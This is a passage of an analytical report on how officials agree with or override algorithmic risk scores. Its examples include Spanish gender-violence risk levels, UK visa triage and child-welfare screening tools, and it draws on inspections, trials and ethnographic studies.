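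Accounts of the older system differ on what officers could change. Eticas reports that they could only raise the level, but according to the ministry's book, they could assign whichever level they thought appropriate. The current rules are in *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), issued by the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, the ministry's security department. They allow officers only to raise the level, and only because of signs that the form does not capture.

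When officers may raise a risk level but not lower it, the recorded agreement rate overstates how often they agree. Suppose officers think that 50 of 1,000 levels are too low and another 50 are too high. They raise the first 50 but cannot lower the others. The records then show 95 percent agreement, although the officers agreed with only 90 percent of the levels.

Officers may also influence the level without overriding it. The instruction lets them complete the initial form as often as necessary within 72 hours, mainly to replace "don't know" answers as information comes in. Only the last version goes into the police report. An officer who doubts the level could therefore reconsider a borderline answer, and the final assessment would show no disagreement.

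### What the newer version changed

Police have used a new platform, VioGén-2, since October 2024, according to Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática's *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025). The rules in the instruction, which took effect in mid-2025, abolished the lowest of the five risk levels, "no risk detected", partly because some women at that level later suffered serious attacks. Cases that would have been at that level now count as low risk. The software does not learn from new cases, and its thresholds stay fixed while it runs.

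*Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (The New York Times, 2025) reports that the government announced the overhaul after questions about the system's effectiveness. About 8 percent of women at the old lowest level and 14 percent of those at low risk had reported further harm. The New York Times found in a judicial review of 98 killings that 55 of the women had been at one of those two levels.

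By Eticas' figures, the two lowest levels held between 87 and 94 percent of active cases in every year from 2015 to 2021. About nine-tenths of cases therefore accounted for 56 percent of the deaths, which suggests that the levels separate more dangerous cases from less dangerous ones. The comparison is rough, because the deaths and the case counts may cover different years and women at higher levels received more protection. In 2021, an officer looking for the woman most likely to be killed would have had to find her among roughly 60,000 active cases at the two lowest levels, so the 55 deaths don't necessarily show that officers should have overridden the software far more often.

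The dispute has continued under VioGén-2. Madrid's regional government has asked for a review of the risk protocols because three of the last four women killed in the region had a low risk rating. Four deaths are too few to show whether the new version performs better or worse than the old one.

### Poland's profiles of unemployed people

Clerks in Polish employment offices departed from the software's recommendation even less often. From 2014, the software used each unemployed person's answers to assign one of three profiles, which determined what kinds of help the office could offer. Clerks could change the profile but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to ministry figures published by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group.

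In 2018, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that a statute, not a ministerial regulation, should have set out which data the offices collected for profiling. Parliament abolished the scheme in 2019. The ruling did not settle whether clerks had been exercising any judgement.

### Agreement before and after the score

Suppose an agency has 1,000 cases and its system recommends action in 200 of them. Officials who cannot see the recommendations act in 150 cases, including 110 of those 200.

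| | System recommends action | System recommends no action |
|---|---|---|
| Officials act | 110 | 40 |
| Officials do not act | 90 | 760 |

Before seeing the system's recommendations, the officials agree with it in 870 cases, the sum of 110 and 760. Once they can see the recommendations, they agree in 950. Disagreements fall from 130 to 50, or by 62 percent, and that change measures the system's influence. In another agency, officials might have agreed in 950 cases before seeing a score, and the same 95 percent agreement rate would then be consistent with the system having no influence.

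Some agreement is also inevitable when most cases call for no action. The officials would still have agreed with the system in about 710 of the 1,000 cases if they had picked their 150 at random, and in 800 if they had never acted.

To measure how officials decide without the score, an agency can hide it in a random sample of cases, as the Larimer County trial did, or ask officials to record a provisional decision before they see it. In Spain, for example, an officer could choose a risk level before the software displayed its own. The second method is cheaper, but officials may be more likely to stick to a decision they have recorded, which would make the score look less influential than it normally is.

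Neither method varies the score itself. Lee and colleagues did vary it, and they use the term *algorithmic sensitivity* for how much decisions change with an arbitrary choice between models. This sensitivity can be measured without knowing which decisions were right, so a highly influential score could be improving decisions or making them worse.

### What to record beside the count

The direction of each override matters because the same agreement rate can have very different consequences. In the example, if all 80 lost disagreements were cases where only the system favoured action, officials would act in 230 cases instead of 150. If 40 were of that kind and the other 40 were cases where only the officials favoured action, they would still act in 150. Agreement is 95 percent either way. A breakdown by type of person can also show which groups overrides favour. In Virginia, judges were lenient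 towards young defendants despite their high risk scores, according to research by Stevenson and Doleac that Lee and colleagues summarise.

Agencies also need to check whether overrides were right. Officials can override a reasonable number of recommendations but choose the wrong cases. The fault in Allegheny County's tool made a partial check possible, because researchers could recalculate the scores. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

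In Spain, outcomes alone cannot show whether an officer was right to change a woman's risk level. If an officer raises the level and nobody attacks her, the officer may have been too cautious or the extra protection may have worked. An agency could instead ask experienced reviewers to assess a random sample of files without seeing the level or the officer's decision. The reviewers could also be wrong, but the score would not have influenced them.

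The time spent on each case helps show whether an official had a real chance to find a reason to disagree. A visa officer with a daily target may accept a rating because rereading the documents would take too long. Eticas cites research suggesting that Spanish police relied more on the automatic result when the pandemic increased their workload. A median time per case can hide rushed decisions if officials spend an hour on some files and seconds on others, so agencies should also record the spread.

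Who has to approve an override also matters, as does whether officials must give a reason for accepting the recommendation. In Allegheny, a screener needed a supervisor to override a mandatory investigation. In Spain, an officer who disagreed with the recommendation had to explain why, but the ministry's book doesn't mention any such requirement for officers who agreed. Asking officials for a reason whether they agree or disagree would make the effort more equal, although they might start pasting in a standard sentence.

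Raising a case's risk level in Spain also creates more work for police. Under the current protocol, they must normally reassess a low-risk case within 60 or 90 days, depending on whether court measures are in force, and a medium-risk case within 30 days. They must reassess high-risk cases within seven days and extreme-risk cases within 72 hours. Each level's protection measures are compulsory, so an officer who raises the risk level in many cases may commit colleagues to more work than the unit can do.

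### A limited budget of overrides

If overriding is burdensome, an official may save overrides for the cases where they matter most. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) model this idea mathematically in *Budgeting Discretion*. A caseworker makes a fixed number of decisions and can override the default in only some of them. In each decision, two households need the same place. The default gives it to the household in greater need, but sometimes the other household would benefit more. The gain from an override is the difference between the two benefits, or zero if the needier household would benefit at least as much.

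The caseworker's best strategy is to override when:

gain now ≥ *V*(*τ* − 1, *k*) − *V*(*τ* − 1, *k* − 1)

Here *τ* is the number of decisions left, including the current one, and *k* is the number of overrides left. *V* is the total benefit the caseworker can expect from the remaining decisions. The right-hand side is therefore the future benefit lost by using an override now.

Suppose a caseworker has two decisions to make and can override only one recommendation. Overriding gains nothing in half of all decisions and an average of 10 units in the other half. An override saved for the second decision is therefore worth 5 units on average, so the caseworker should use it on the first only if the gain is at least 5. If the gain is 4, the caseworker does best to accept the recommendation, despite thinking it is the worse choice for that case, and the records will count this as agreement. Similarly,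 if a caseworker can override only five of every 100 recommendations, the records will show at least 95 percent agreement, however bad the recommendations are.

The timing depends on how much the gains vary. If every available gain is 10, the caseworker has a 50 percent chance of using the override at the first decision. If nine in ten of the available gains are 1 and the rest are 91, the average is still 10 and the threshold is still 5, but that chance falls to 5 percent. Two offices whose staff have equally good judgement could therefore have different agreement rates because the gains in one office are mostly small with a few very large ones. Pokharel and colleagues prove that multiplying all the gains by the same number does not change how often the caseworker should override, because the threshold rises by the same factor.

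The researchers compared the model with records of homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there placed households in emergency shelters or in transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. The caseworkers had no formal scoring tool, so the researchers used 34 facts about each household to fit a simple decision tree that reproduced the usual pattern of placements. They counted a placement as an override if it differed from the tree's prediction.

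Caseworkers were less likely to send a household to a shelter against the tree's prediction when more households had left transitional housing in the previous week. An increase of one standard deviation, or 4.4 households, was associated with 19 percent lower odds of such a placement. The odds of placing a household in transitional housing against the prediction were 10 percent higher, but chance could explain that result. Overrides were also more common on Mondays than later in the week, and in October, when the US federal fiscal year begins, than in most other months.

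This fits a model in which caseworkers override more freely when places are available. But Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that simpler explanations based on scarcity predict the same pattern, and that staffing or a different mix of cases could explain the calendar patterns. They argue that the results do not just reflect the number of free places, because they compared households with the same predicted placement. This comparison does not fully rule out that explanation, because the tree used facts about households, not vacancies, so a household that went to a shelter because transitional housing was full could still count as an override.

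The St. Louis caseworkers also never saw the tree's recommendations, and the data do not show that anyone limited how often they could depart from the usual pattern. A direct test would need an agency that shows staff a recommendation, limits overrides or charges for them, and records when each official overrides.

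## Inspections of visa triage

Workload can limit how often officials depart from a recommendation, and the evidence of this from UK visa offices is unusually direct. The chief inspector of borders and immigration published reports in 2017, 2023 and 2026 that covered the Home Office's triage of visa applications. Inspectors can read files, request internal statistics and question the officers who decide. They do not control which rating each applicant gets, so they can describe the pressure to follow a rating better than they can measure the rating's effect on decisions.

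### Ratings and decisions in Croydon

Bolt's 2017 inspection covered decision-making centres in Croydon, in south London, and Istanbul. The streaming tool was a decision tree, so a single yes/no question could change an application's rating. Staff in Croydon recalled that temporarily deleting one question had turned some green applications amber, which meant extra checks for applicants whose circumstances had not changed.

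The table shows what Croydon's officers decided on visit visas in January and February 2017. The last column shows how many decisions managers expected an officer to make in a full day on applications of that colour.

| Rating | Applications | Granted | Refused | Daily target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 96.36% | 3.64% | 75 |
| Amber | 3,662 | 81.08% | 18.92% | 35 |
| Red | 6,421 | 48.59% | 51.41% | 25 |

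Officers granted almost half of the red applications, so a red rating did not mean automatic refusal. When people applied to settle in the UK, officers granted 72 percent of red applications but only 62.5 percent of amber ones, although Bolt does not say how many cases this involved.

By these figures, officers went against the rating about 3,600 times in two months, refusing about 494 green applications and granting about 3,120 red ones. A manager had to review each of these decisions. Croydon had filled only five of its eight manager posts, so each manager would have had about 720 reviews, or 18 every working day, as well as staff to supervise. Managers told the inspectors that they had been unable to check a random sample of other decisions.

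About 16,400 decisions matched the tool's green or red rating. These needed a review only if something else, such as suspected deception, triggered one. They included about 3,300 refusals, so an applicant wrongly rated red could be refused a visa without a second person looking at the file. An officer needed a manager's approval to grant the same application. In an office short of managers, this requirement gave officers a reason to refuse that was unrelated to the applicant. The figures do not show how often it affected a decision.

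### Three minutes for a decision

An officer who met Croydon's targets in a working day of seven and a half hours had six minutes for a green application, 13 for an amber one and 18 for a red one. Istanbul also had a "super green" rating for people who had travelled to the UK before and were applying in similar circumstances. The Home Office said "limited or no judgement was required" for these applications. Junior staff could decide them, with a target of 100 a day, so the official's decision was close to nominal by design.

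In late 2016, officers in Istanbul each averaged 137 visit visa decisions a day, or just over three minutes per decision. Bolt concluded that this left little time to consider the evidence carefully, especially in amber and red cases. Senior managers replied that they had borrowed officers from elsewhere and that some staff may have worked longer days, so the true pace may have been slower.

Officers in Istanbul already averaged about 90 decisions a day in June and July 2016, before the office adopted the tool in August, so the tool was not the only reason for the speed.

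### Explaining the refusal gap

Officers in Croydon refused applications rated red 14 times as often as those rated green. The gap could come from real differences between applicants, the extra checks or the label itself. Officers had three times as long to find problems in a red application.

Suppose officers receive 1,000 green and 1,000 red applications. If the tool is accurate, an unhurried officer who cannot see the ratings might refuse 36 of the green applications and 514 of the red ones. If the tool is worthless, the same officer might refuse 250 in each group. Hurried officers who see the worthless ratings could still refuse 36 green applications and 514 red ones. They would miss most of the problems in the green group, but in the red group they would find all 250 and refuse another 264 people by resolving doubts against them. The refusal rates in the first and last examples both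 match Croydon's, but the ratings and the procedures attached to them cause none of the gap between the groups in the first example and all of it in the last.

Reviewing a sample of the files without the ratings could show which is closer to the truth, but the files often contained too little information. Officers had guidance to keep no supporting documents when they granted a green application, so the decisions managers were least likely to review were also the hardest to check later. For 81 of 409 decisions across both centres, inspectors could not confirm from the documents on file that the decision was reasonable.

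In Croydon, 25 of 40 granted visit applications had incomplete or generic notes. In 13 of these, officers used almost the same paragraph, stating that they were satisfied with the evidence but giving no facts about the applicant. In one amber case, the note recorded extra checks that the Home Office later admitted nobody had carried out.

The inspectors did find one sign that the rating influenced decisions. Managers described it as only an indicator, but they seemed to use it to justify particular decisions that inspectors disputed. This is better evidence of how managers defended decisions than of how officers made them.

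Inspectors disputed 30 decisions, 27 of them refusals, and the Home Office had revoked seven by the time of the report. The sample contained more refusals than grants, so officers were not necessarily more likely to err when refusing a visa. One of the revoked refusals shows that extra checks protect an applicant only if the officer takes account of the results. A delivery driver's employer was paying for a family trip to the UK and had already confirmed the details to the Home Office. The officer still refused the visa, citing a lack of evidence about the driver's finances, and the driver missed the trip.

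### The legal challenge and the new routing system

In early 2020, the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a digital rights group, challenged the streaming tool in court. According to *An inspection of visit visa operations* (Neal, 2023), they argued that the tool discriminated unlawfully by race and contained feedback loops that could lead to further discriminatory decisions. The Home Office suspended the tool that August, before any court had ruled on its lawfulness.

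The first replacement considered four things:

- whether the applicant had recently travelled to the UK or Ireland, or lived in certain European countries
- whether the trip would cost no more than 10 percent of the applicant's annual income
- whether the applicant or a financial sponsor had been in work for the past two years
- whether the stay would be shorter than a month

An application that met at least three of these conditions was "non-complex". In October 2021 the Home Office began using nationality again, with a list of nationalities whose applications officers could examine more rigorously. This is direct discrimination, which UK equality law permits here if a minister authorises it. The CARS system followed a month later.

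A nationality can get onto the list because many of its citizens have claimed asylum in the UK or because officers have refused many of their applications on grounds of deception. A narrower feedback loop could persist through these refusals, since officers who check one nationality's documents more often will also find more of its forgeries.

The Home Office's *Complexity Application Routing Solution* (2023), the guidance for visit visa staff, sets out how CARS routes an application:

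1. The software looks for a match with a risk profile, or with details such as a telephone number from an earlier fraudulent application. A match makes the application complex.
2. If there is no match, the software looks for one strong indicator. A history of complying with UK immigration law can make the application non-complex, while a declared criminal record makes it complex.
3. If it finds no strong indicator, it checks nine weaker attributes that count in the applicant's favour. Any three make the application non-complex, provided that at least one comes from the more important of two tiers. All other applications are complex.

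An applicant with few favourable attributes therefore goes into the complex stream by default, even if nothing in the application suggests a risk.

Junior officers may decide only non-complex applications, and they may grant visas but not refuse them. If they doubt that an applicant meets the rules, they must pass the case to a more senior officer. The Home Office insists that CARS is neither automated decision-making nor machine learning, but staff still use some of the old vocabulary. They enter the result under "Change risk rating" and give the reason as "outcome of streaming tool".

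### A favourable inspection in 2023

Neal was largely positive about the new system. His inspectors examined 100 applications and found that CARS had routed 99 correctly, although officers should then have moved three to the complex stream. In 81 cases, the inspectors saw no evidence that the routing had influenced the decision. In the other 19, the notes included a statement that the officer had taken the routing into account. Staff said this was standard wording, and the Home Office said its purpose was to show that an officer of the right grade had decided the case.

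This is weaker support for CARS than it seems. "Correctly routed" means the outcome fitted the system's criteria, and those criteria could be a poor guide to risk. Case notes are also unlikely to reveal any influence on officers, who may not notice it or write it down.

Senior officers told the inspectors they did not look at the routing when deciding. But since complex applications go to senior officers, they would often know the routing without looking. One manager wanted officers to see why an application had seemed risky, because otherwise they might miss something. That is a sensible reason to share the information, but it assumes the information will affect some decisions.

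Junior officers sometimes disagreed with the routing. Of the applications received on 1 November 2022, about 3,600 started as non-complex, and staff later moved 529 (15 percent) of them to the complex stream. Some of these moves may have corrected data-entry errors, which officers said were common. Even so, a rate of 15 percent makes it unlikely that junior officers simply approved whatever reached them.

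When a junior officer disagreed with the triage and passed a case on, it did not count towards the daily target of 40 to 50 decisions. Applicants also waited longer, with about 66 percent of these cases taking more than 15 working days, compared with 7 percent of those that stayed non-complex.

For one nationality, refusing an application was easier than granting it. The risk profiles called for extra checks before an officer considered the application, but a manager said this had created too much work. Under the new arrangement, officers could refuse such an application without the checks, but had to send it for checks before granting it.

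Some profiles were also very broad. CARS had 42 profiles at the end of 2022, and 41 of them routed applications as complex. One profile covered everyone of a particular nationality who applied for a six-month visa at a particular application centre. About 6 percent of the people who matched it had claimed asylum after receiving a visa. The profile required no specific check, and the inspectors struggled to see how it would address the risk. The Home Office replied that a decision by a more senior officer was itself additional scrutiny.

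Staff had added their own rules. One centre used an unofficial digital notebook to decide which applications needed extra checks, and some of its entries referred to legally protected characteristics without any assessment of their effect on equality. Officers at one centre had to refer all first-time travellers from Africa to a senior caseworker, a rule for which Neal's inspectors could not establish a legal basis. Staff judgement was meant to be a safeguard, but these staff were profiling applicants more crudely than the official policy allowed.

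### More profiles and high targets

By 2025, CARS had more than 200 risk profiles for visit visas. In an inspection report published in June 2026, Tuckett agrees that CARS makes the service more efficient but pays more attention to the conditions in which officers decide. The daily targets for visit visas were 22 to 35 decisions for complex applications and 35 to 80 for non-complex ones, depending on the countries. One officer said of the harder countries, "I am fighting for my life".

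Officers who handled student visas, some of which also go through CARS, said they could not realistically read every document and still meet their targets. Some junior officers felt that senior managers expected them to grant every non-complex application. If so, they would have little real power to pass on doubtful cases, though they still found some that needed closer scrutiny. The inspectors heard of no attempt to measure whether the targets led to more overstaying or other abuse.

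Applications routed as complex did not always get extra checks. CARS routed 29,402 student applications as complex between March 2024 and April 2025, and 43 percent of them had no interview or other additional check. Officers granted 69 percent of the complex applications and refused 23 percent, and most of the rest were withdrawn.

When officers did ask for checks, they often got no reply. Over 18 months, the Home Office received no response to 36,263 requests to verify documents for visit visas. Staff waited three days, sent a reminder, waited another three days and then recorded the document as "unable to verify". The officer then decided on the remaining evidence, so a check could delay an application without giving the officer any more information.

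Managers now check some decisions that agree with the routing, which Croydon's managers had no time to do in 2017. For an experienced visit visa officer, they check at least a quarter of the non-complex decisions made on one day each month. That minimum is a little over 1 percent of the officer's non-complex decisions, assuming 20 working days a month. The policy Neal described called for reviewing 10 percent of decisions every day, but his inspectors found that centres were not fully following it.

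Tuckett's report recommends that the Home Office make sure its targets do not compromise the quality of decisions, and that it be more open about how CARS works. While the profiles remain secret, a refused applicant has little chance of showing that one of them affected the outcome.

### Recommendations for immigration enforcement

The Home Office also uses software called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) in cases involving people already in the UK. IPIC applies rules to immigration records and recommends which cases officials should work on next and what action they should consider. The department says it does not use IPIC for visa applications, removal directions or immigration bail decisions.

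The *Decision notice* (2024) from the ICO, the UK's information regulator, sets out the Home Office's account of the official's role. An official can accept or reject each recommendation, and there are no targets for either. Accepting a recommendation does not start the action, because the official must still enter it in the main casework system. The Home Office says it encourages staff to reject recommendations they consider inappropriate, and that it checks a random sample of data from the system each year.

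The ICO accepted this account in a dispute over whether the Home Office could withhold parts of its internal documents, but it did not test how officials behave.

The Guardian reported in November 2024 that rejecting a recommendation takes more work than accepting one, citing training manuals obtained by the campaign group Privacy International. Officials who rejected a recommendation had to write an explanation and tick boxes for their reasons. Those who accepted one clicked a button and confirmed that they had updated the other systems, without explaining why they accepted it. An official who was unsure therefore had a reason to accept, though the manuals cannot show how often officials accepted for that reason.

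### Canada and the Netherlands

In Canada's visitor visa system, software may approve eligibility, but only officers can refuse an application. This resembles the UK's rule for junior officers, and both arrangements make a quick refusal less likely. Neither ensures equal treatment, because applicants who don't get the quick route may face longer waits and closer scrutiny. A higher refusal rate among them would be as hard to interpret as the higher rate in Croydon.

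Canadian applicants have also gone to court over Chinook, a tool the immigration department introduced in 2018. Chinook displays information from many applications in a Microsoft Excel spreadsheet, where officers can also prepare notes for their decisions. The department says Chinook does not use artificial intelligence or make decisions. Critics fear it encourages officers to process applications in bulk and give standard reasons for refusal.

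In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an Iranian entrepreneur challenged the refusal of his work permit, partly because the officer had used Chinook. The Federal Court dismissed his case. It found that an officer had made the decision, even if software had assembled some of the input, and it judged the case on whether the decision was reasonable.

Under this approach, an applicant can successfully challenge a badly reasoned refusal without proving how the software works. But standard reasons can look adequate even if the officer barely read the file. A court that examines only the reasons and the record may therefore uphold a decision without finding out how much the officer contributed to it.

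The Dutch foreign ministry began profiling applicants for short-stay visas in 2015, according to a 2023 investigation by Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, and the newspaper NRC. The system calculated a risk score from characteristics including nationality, age and gender, and applicants with high scores went through a more intensive procedure. The ministry's data protection officer had warned that this could be discriminatory. The ministry maintained that its staff still decided each application. A high score could still mean more questions and a longer wait before that decision.

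## Observation of officials and interviews with them

To find out what an official thinks on seeing a high score, researchers have to sit beside officials, record their meetings or ask them.

### What caseworkers said about the score

Douglas County, Colorado, agreed to film its screening meetings during the randomised trial, which gave Eiermann and colleagues unusually direct evidence. The county filmed 52 meetings, and research assistants transcribed the 41 usable recordings word for word. These recordings cover 207 reports of maltreatment, some of which went to teams that could see the risk score. The researchers grouped the caseworkers' remarks into themes that emerged from the transcripts, doing so twice independently and then resolving disagreements.

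Under the county's procedure, a team read the family's history and the caller's account, discussed the case and reached a first view before opening the score. Cases took 12 minutes on average, ranging from one to 40.

When a low score followed a decision to close a report, or a high score followed a decision to investigate, caseworkers said something like "makes sense" and moved on. The researchers never heard anyone question a score that matched the team's decision.

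Caseworkers found scores in the middle of little use, because they had to choose between investigating and closing. One team that couldn't decide opened the score, found an 8, and said that was roughly how they felt. Another caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed the chance of removal at each score, so teams could have agreed on a level of risk that justified an investigation, but none did. At the time, even a score of 20 meant only a 35 percent chance that the child would be removed within two years.

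Staff had most to say about a score when it was extreme and conflicted with their own judgment. They usually kept their decision and looked for a fault in the score. Some argued that the tool gave too much weight to the past. One team, for example, closed a report with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the old concerns. Others suspected that particular facts, such as a parent's drinking, had too much effect on the score. Staff also pointed to information the tool could not take into account, including whether the caller was trustworthy, which adult the child was staying with, and whether a counsellor was already helping the family.

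Many of the caseworkers' reasons for departing from a score were good, since the model did not use the current allegation. Others rested on a misunderstanding of how the tool had produced the score, although the caseworker could still be right to depart from it. One caseworker thought a score was low because the only history was a drink-driving charge, but the model did not use parents' criminal records. Staff had received three hours of training, and some admitted that they had not read the materials.

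The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision, both times towards more intervention. In one, a team had planned to close a report of physical abuse, but a score of 16 led it to take a child's unexplained cuts more seriously. In the other, a score of 20 prompted a team to alert colleagues who were handling an earlier report about the same child.

Eiermann and colleagues also tested whether teams investigated more often at higher scores and found no association. The estimate is imprecise, and is compatible with the odds of an investigation at a score of 20 being anywhere from about a sixth to three times the odds at a score of 1. The test also can't show whether the score influenced decisions, because it measures only whether they agreed with it. The transcripts are better evidence that staff seldom changed their minds.

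Caseworkers opened the score when they were supposed to, and they criticised particular scores without objecting to the county having a tool. They did not describe the tool as a threat to their professional authority. The researchers suggest this may be because it was new, or because caseworkers often stay in the job only briefly and have a weaker position than judges. Staff also had little to resist, since the county had kept its familiar meetings and left the decision to them.

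*A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies* (Farley, Loper and colleagues, 2023) reports similar views from 26 interviews at two county agencies. Supervisors in particular valued the tool as extra information and a source of accountability. Practitioners said that it was hard to understand and that its predictions could be inconsistent with the referral or the law. Neither county is named, but their staff, like those in the Colorado counties, decided in teams and took part in research. The two counties may therefore include one of the Colorado counties, in which case the interviews would not be independent confirmation.

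### A number without reasons

Screeners in Allegheny County had less freedom than Douglas County's teams, because only a supervisor could close a report with a score of 18 or more. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues watched and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors there during two visits.

Most of these staff knew very little about the model, although the county had used it for about five years. Their training covered how to run the tool and view the score. The screen displayed a number or a mandatory message, with no reasons. One screener asked the interviewer how the tool worked, and another compared using it to "religious faith". The county had published technical documents online but deliberately told its staff little, because the tool's designers worried that people who understood the model would adjust the inputs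 to get the score they wanted.

Staff worked out what they could about the tool for themselves. They bet on what a score would be before running it, and discussed surprising results across their desks. Some ran it twice, once with a relative included and once without, to see how much that person's records affected the score.

Their guesses about what affected the score were often good. They correctly believed that repeated referrals raised it. But they also thought that having more people in a report raised it, when having more children lowered it. One supervisor thought that receiving public assistance drove the score up, although the model had stopped using welfare records in 2018. A screener told the researchers that the allegations made no difference, then reran a case with new allegations and saw the score rise. The model had included broad categories of allegation since 2018.

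These beliefs affected how much weight staff gave a score. If separated parents kept reporting each other during a custody dispute, a screener might discount the resulting high score. In another case, staff overrode a high score that seemed to come mainly from the records of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. This supports the suggestion by De-Arteaga and colleagues that Allegheny's staff could make up for wrong scores because they had information the tool lacked. But a screener who misunderstood how the model worked could dismiss a useful warning just as confidently, and the screen displayed nothing that would help her notice the mistake.

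Screeners asked for more explanation, and one said that even knowing the three biggest influences on a score would help. More explanation might improve screeners' theories about the scores, but in the Dutch police experiment by Selten and colleagues, explanations had no effect on officers' trust.

Some screeners had a deeper objection. They had to judge whether a child was safe now, but the tool predicted whether the child would be removed from home within two years. One pointed out that only the agency can remove a child, so its involvement makes removal more likely. Giving screeners more information about the model's inputs would not settle this disagreement.

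### Who answers for an override

Allegheny County DHS's *Predictive Risk Algorithms* (2024) states that screeners "always maintain the discretion" to weigh the score with everything else they know. Staff described having less freedom when they spoke to Kawakami and colleagues. They had attended or heard about monthly meetings at which an analytics team discussed how often staff overrode mandatory investigations. None of them knew of an official limit on overrides, but in some months they felt they had exceeded one. Some admitted that they occasionally followed the tool against their own judgement, and one supervisor explained that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

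Staff who overrode the score also had to write an explanation. The tool's designers had intended this to prompt reflection and let staff report errors. Staff found it tedious and said that any replies tended to explain why the score was right. Some had stopped giving feedback. They also believed that they now disagreed with the tool less often than they used to.

According to Kawakami and colleagues, the override rate may have fallen partly because staff no longer thought it was worth objecting. A manager who saw the fall might conclude instead that staff had come to trust the tool.

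The caseworkers who carried out the investigations exerted pressure in the other direction by complaining to supervisors about cases that did not seem to need investigating. Because caseworkers never saw the score, a supervisor who had followed it could not easily explain the decision to them. While the researchers watched, one supervisor closed a report with a score of 13 partly to spare the caseworkers. Staff therefore had reasons largely unrelated to the child both to investigate when the score was mandatory and to close doubtful cases when it was not.

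Staff can have this kind of worry even without a mandatory threshold. In Douglas County, where teams were free to ignore the score, one group feared that a supervisor would reverse its decision to close a report "because of the score". These accounts are evidence of what staff feared and do not establish that anyone was punished for an override, though fear of blame is enough to change a decision.

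### Changing what goes into the score

Allegheny's designers had some reason to worry about manipulation. One staff member told the researchers about holding back when entering allegation types, to avoid raising the score unfairly. Kawakami and colleagues note that staff could change little without making the record less accurate, but still consider manipulation a real concern in child welfare. They cite *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), which studied another agency through months of observing meetings and 20 interviews.

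Suppose a screener thinks a report should be closed, but the tool gives it a score of 18. She removes an uncle from the report because, as far as she knows, he never sees the child. She reruns the tool and gets a 15, so she can now recommend closing the report without anyone having to override a mandatory investigation. She has either corrected a mistake or hidden a danger, depending on whether she is right about the uncle, but her disagreement won't be counted as an override in either case. Spanish police could similarly change a risk level by revising their answers on the form.

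Police can also change a score through their ordinary work. The sociologist Sarah Brayne observed and interviewed staff of the Los Angeles Police Department for a 2017 article and her 2020 book *Predict and Surveil*. Under one programme, people received points for factors such as a violent record or known gang membership, plus one for each recorded contact with the police. An officer who stopped someone because of a high score could raise that score further without trying to manipulate it.

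### Resistance in the police

In a 2021 article, Brayne and Angèle Christin compared how staff in a police department and a criminal court responded to predictive tools. Staff in both places feared that the tools would devalue their skills and let managers watch them more closely. Some were slow to use the tools, and some obscured the data that went into them. Eiermann and colleagues looked for this kind of resistance in Douglas County and did not find it. Whether a tool is also used to supervise staff may help explain the difference, because an officer may resist such a tool even if its predictions are good.

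For an article published in 2021, Ajay Sandhu and Pete Fussey interviewed members of UK police organisations that were designing or testing predictive software. Many knew in detail how errors and biases in police records could distort the predictions, and this made them sceptical. A few were reluctant to use the software at all. But people who help to design or test a system have more opportunity to learn its faults than an officer who is only told where to patrol.

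Brayne and Christin conclude that predictive tools move discretion to less visible parts of an organisation rather than remove it. The Dutch police provide a detailed example.

### The go-between in the Dutch police

The Dutch police introduced the Criminality Anticipation System (CAS) in 2013. It predicts crime for squares of 125 by 125 metres and blocks of four hours. Managers doubted that patrol officers would use its maps without help, so they assigned "intelligence officers" to interpret them. These were mostly former information officers, who had gathered records on request and had fairly low status.

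*Hotspots and Blind Spots* (Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2018) describes the use of crime-prediction maps in one large city, drawing on 410 hours of observation and 18 interviews. The maps could be hard to use. Whole districts sometimes appeared as hot spots, and the system predicted car burglaries in places where cars were not allowed. Intelligence officers could not see which variables had produced a prediction, so they used their own judgement to decide what to pass on.

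In one case, an intelligence officer had to choose between two familiar hot spots and two new ones. She and a colleague picked the new ones because they thought patrol officers would be bored by the same places. Intelligence officers also added possible suspects from other police databases, because a name would give patrols something concrete to look for. They put the hot spots and suspects on one slide for the briefing, which made the suspects look like part of the system's output.

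At one briefing, officers objected that a man on the slide was a much more serious criminal than the predicted nuisance offences suggested. The commander replied that the name came from the intelligence department, so there would surely be a reasonable link between the man and the offences, and the discussion ended. An intelligence officer had found the man in a database and added him by hand.

Patrol officers often assumed that the system was too complex for them to question. Some came to see local officers' knowledge as subjective and the slide as objective, although much of it was another colleague's opinion. Over two years, intelligence officers became the main source for the weekly list of patrol tasks, which local officers had previously written. One intelligence officer said that when she saw a big problem in a neighbourhood, she told patrol officers what to do.

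The usual measures of reliance are misleading when an intelligence officer filters the system's output before patrols see it. Suppose that CAS marks 20 squares, an intelligence officer passes on two, and patrols visit both. The patrol log will show perfect agreement with the system, but the intelligence officer chose which two squares got a car. The patrol officers may have had little real choice, and the software may also have had little influence.

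*In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*, a 2022 article from the same fieldwork, describes how the intelligence officers' role kept growing. They began as messengers who passed on the predictions, then became interpreters, and finally curators who replaced the predictions with their own judgements. This happened mainly because they could not find out how the system produced its results, while they learned more and more about what police managers wanted.

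Their judgements may have been better than the predictions, but neither publication tests this. The problem is accountability, because a resident who wants to know why police keep visiting her street could ask about the software and the patrol officer without learning that a third person made the choice. Fest and colleagues (2023), who studied data professionals in the Dutch police, describe a wider shift of discretion from officers who deal with the public to people who design, build and manage information systems.

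### When officials misjudge their own reliance

Several of Allegheny's screeners said that the score never changed their recommendations. The researchers then watched one of them change a recommendation. She had intended to close a report, but after seeing a high score she decided to recommend an investigation, saying "I have to recommend it", although the score was below the level at which this was mandatory.

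From an interview alone, a researcher would have recorded her as someone who ignored the tool. Officials may also misjudge when they rely on it most. All four supervisors and some of the screeners said that the score helped when they were unsure, and one screener followed it more when in a hurry. If that screener is typical, interviews about ordinary days will understate the score's influence on busy ones. This is a particular concern for visa officers with daily targets.

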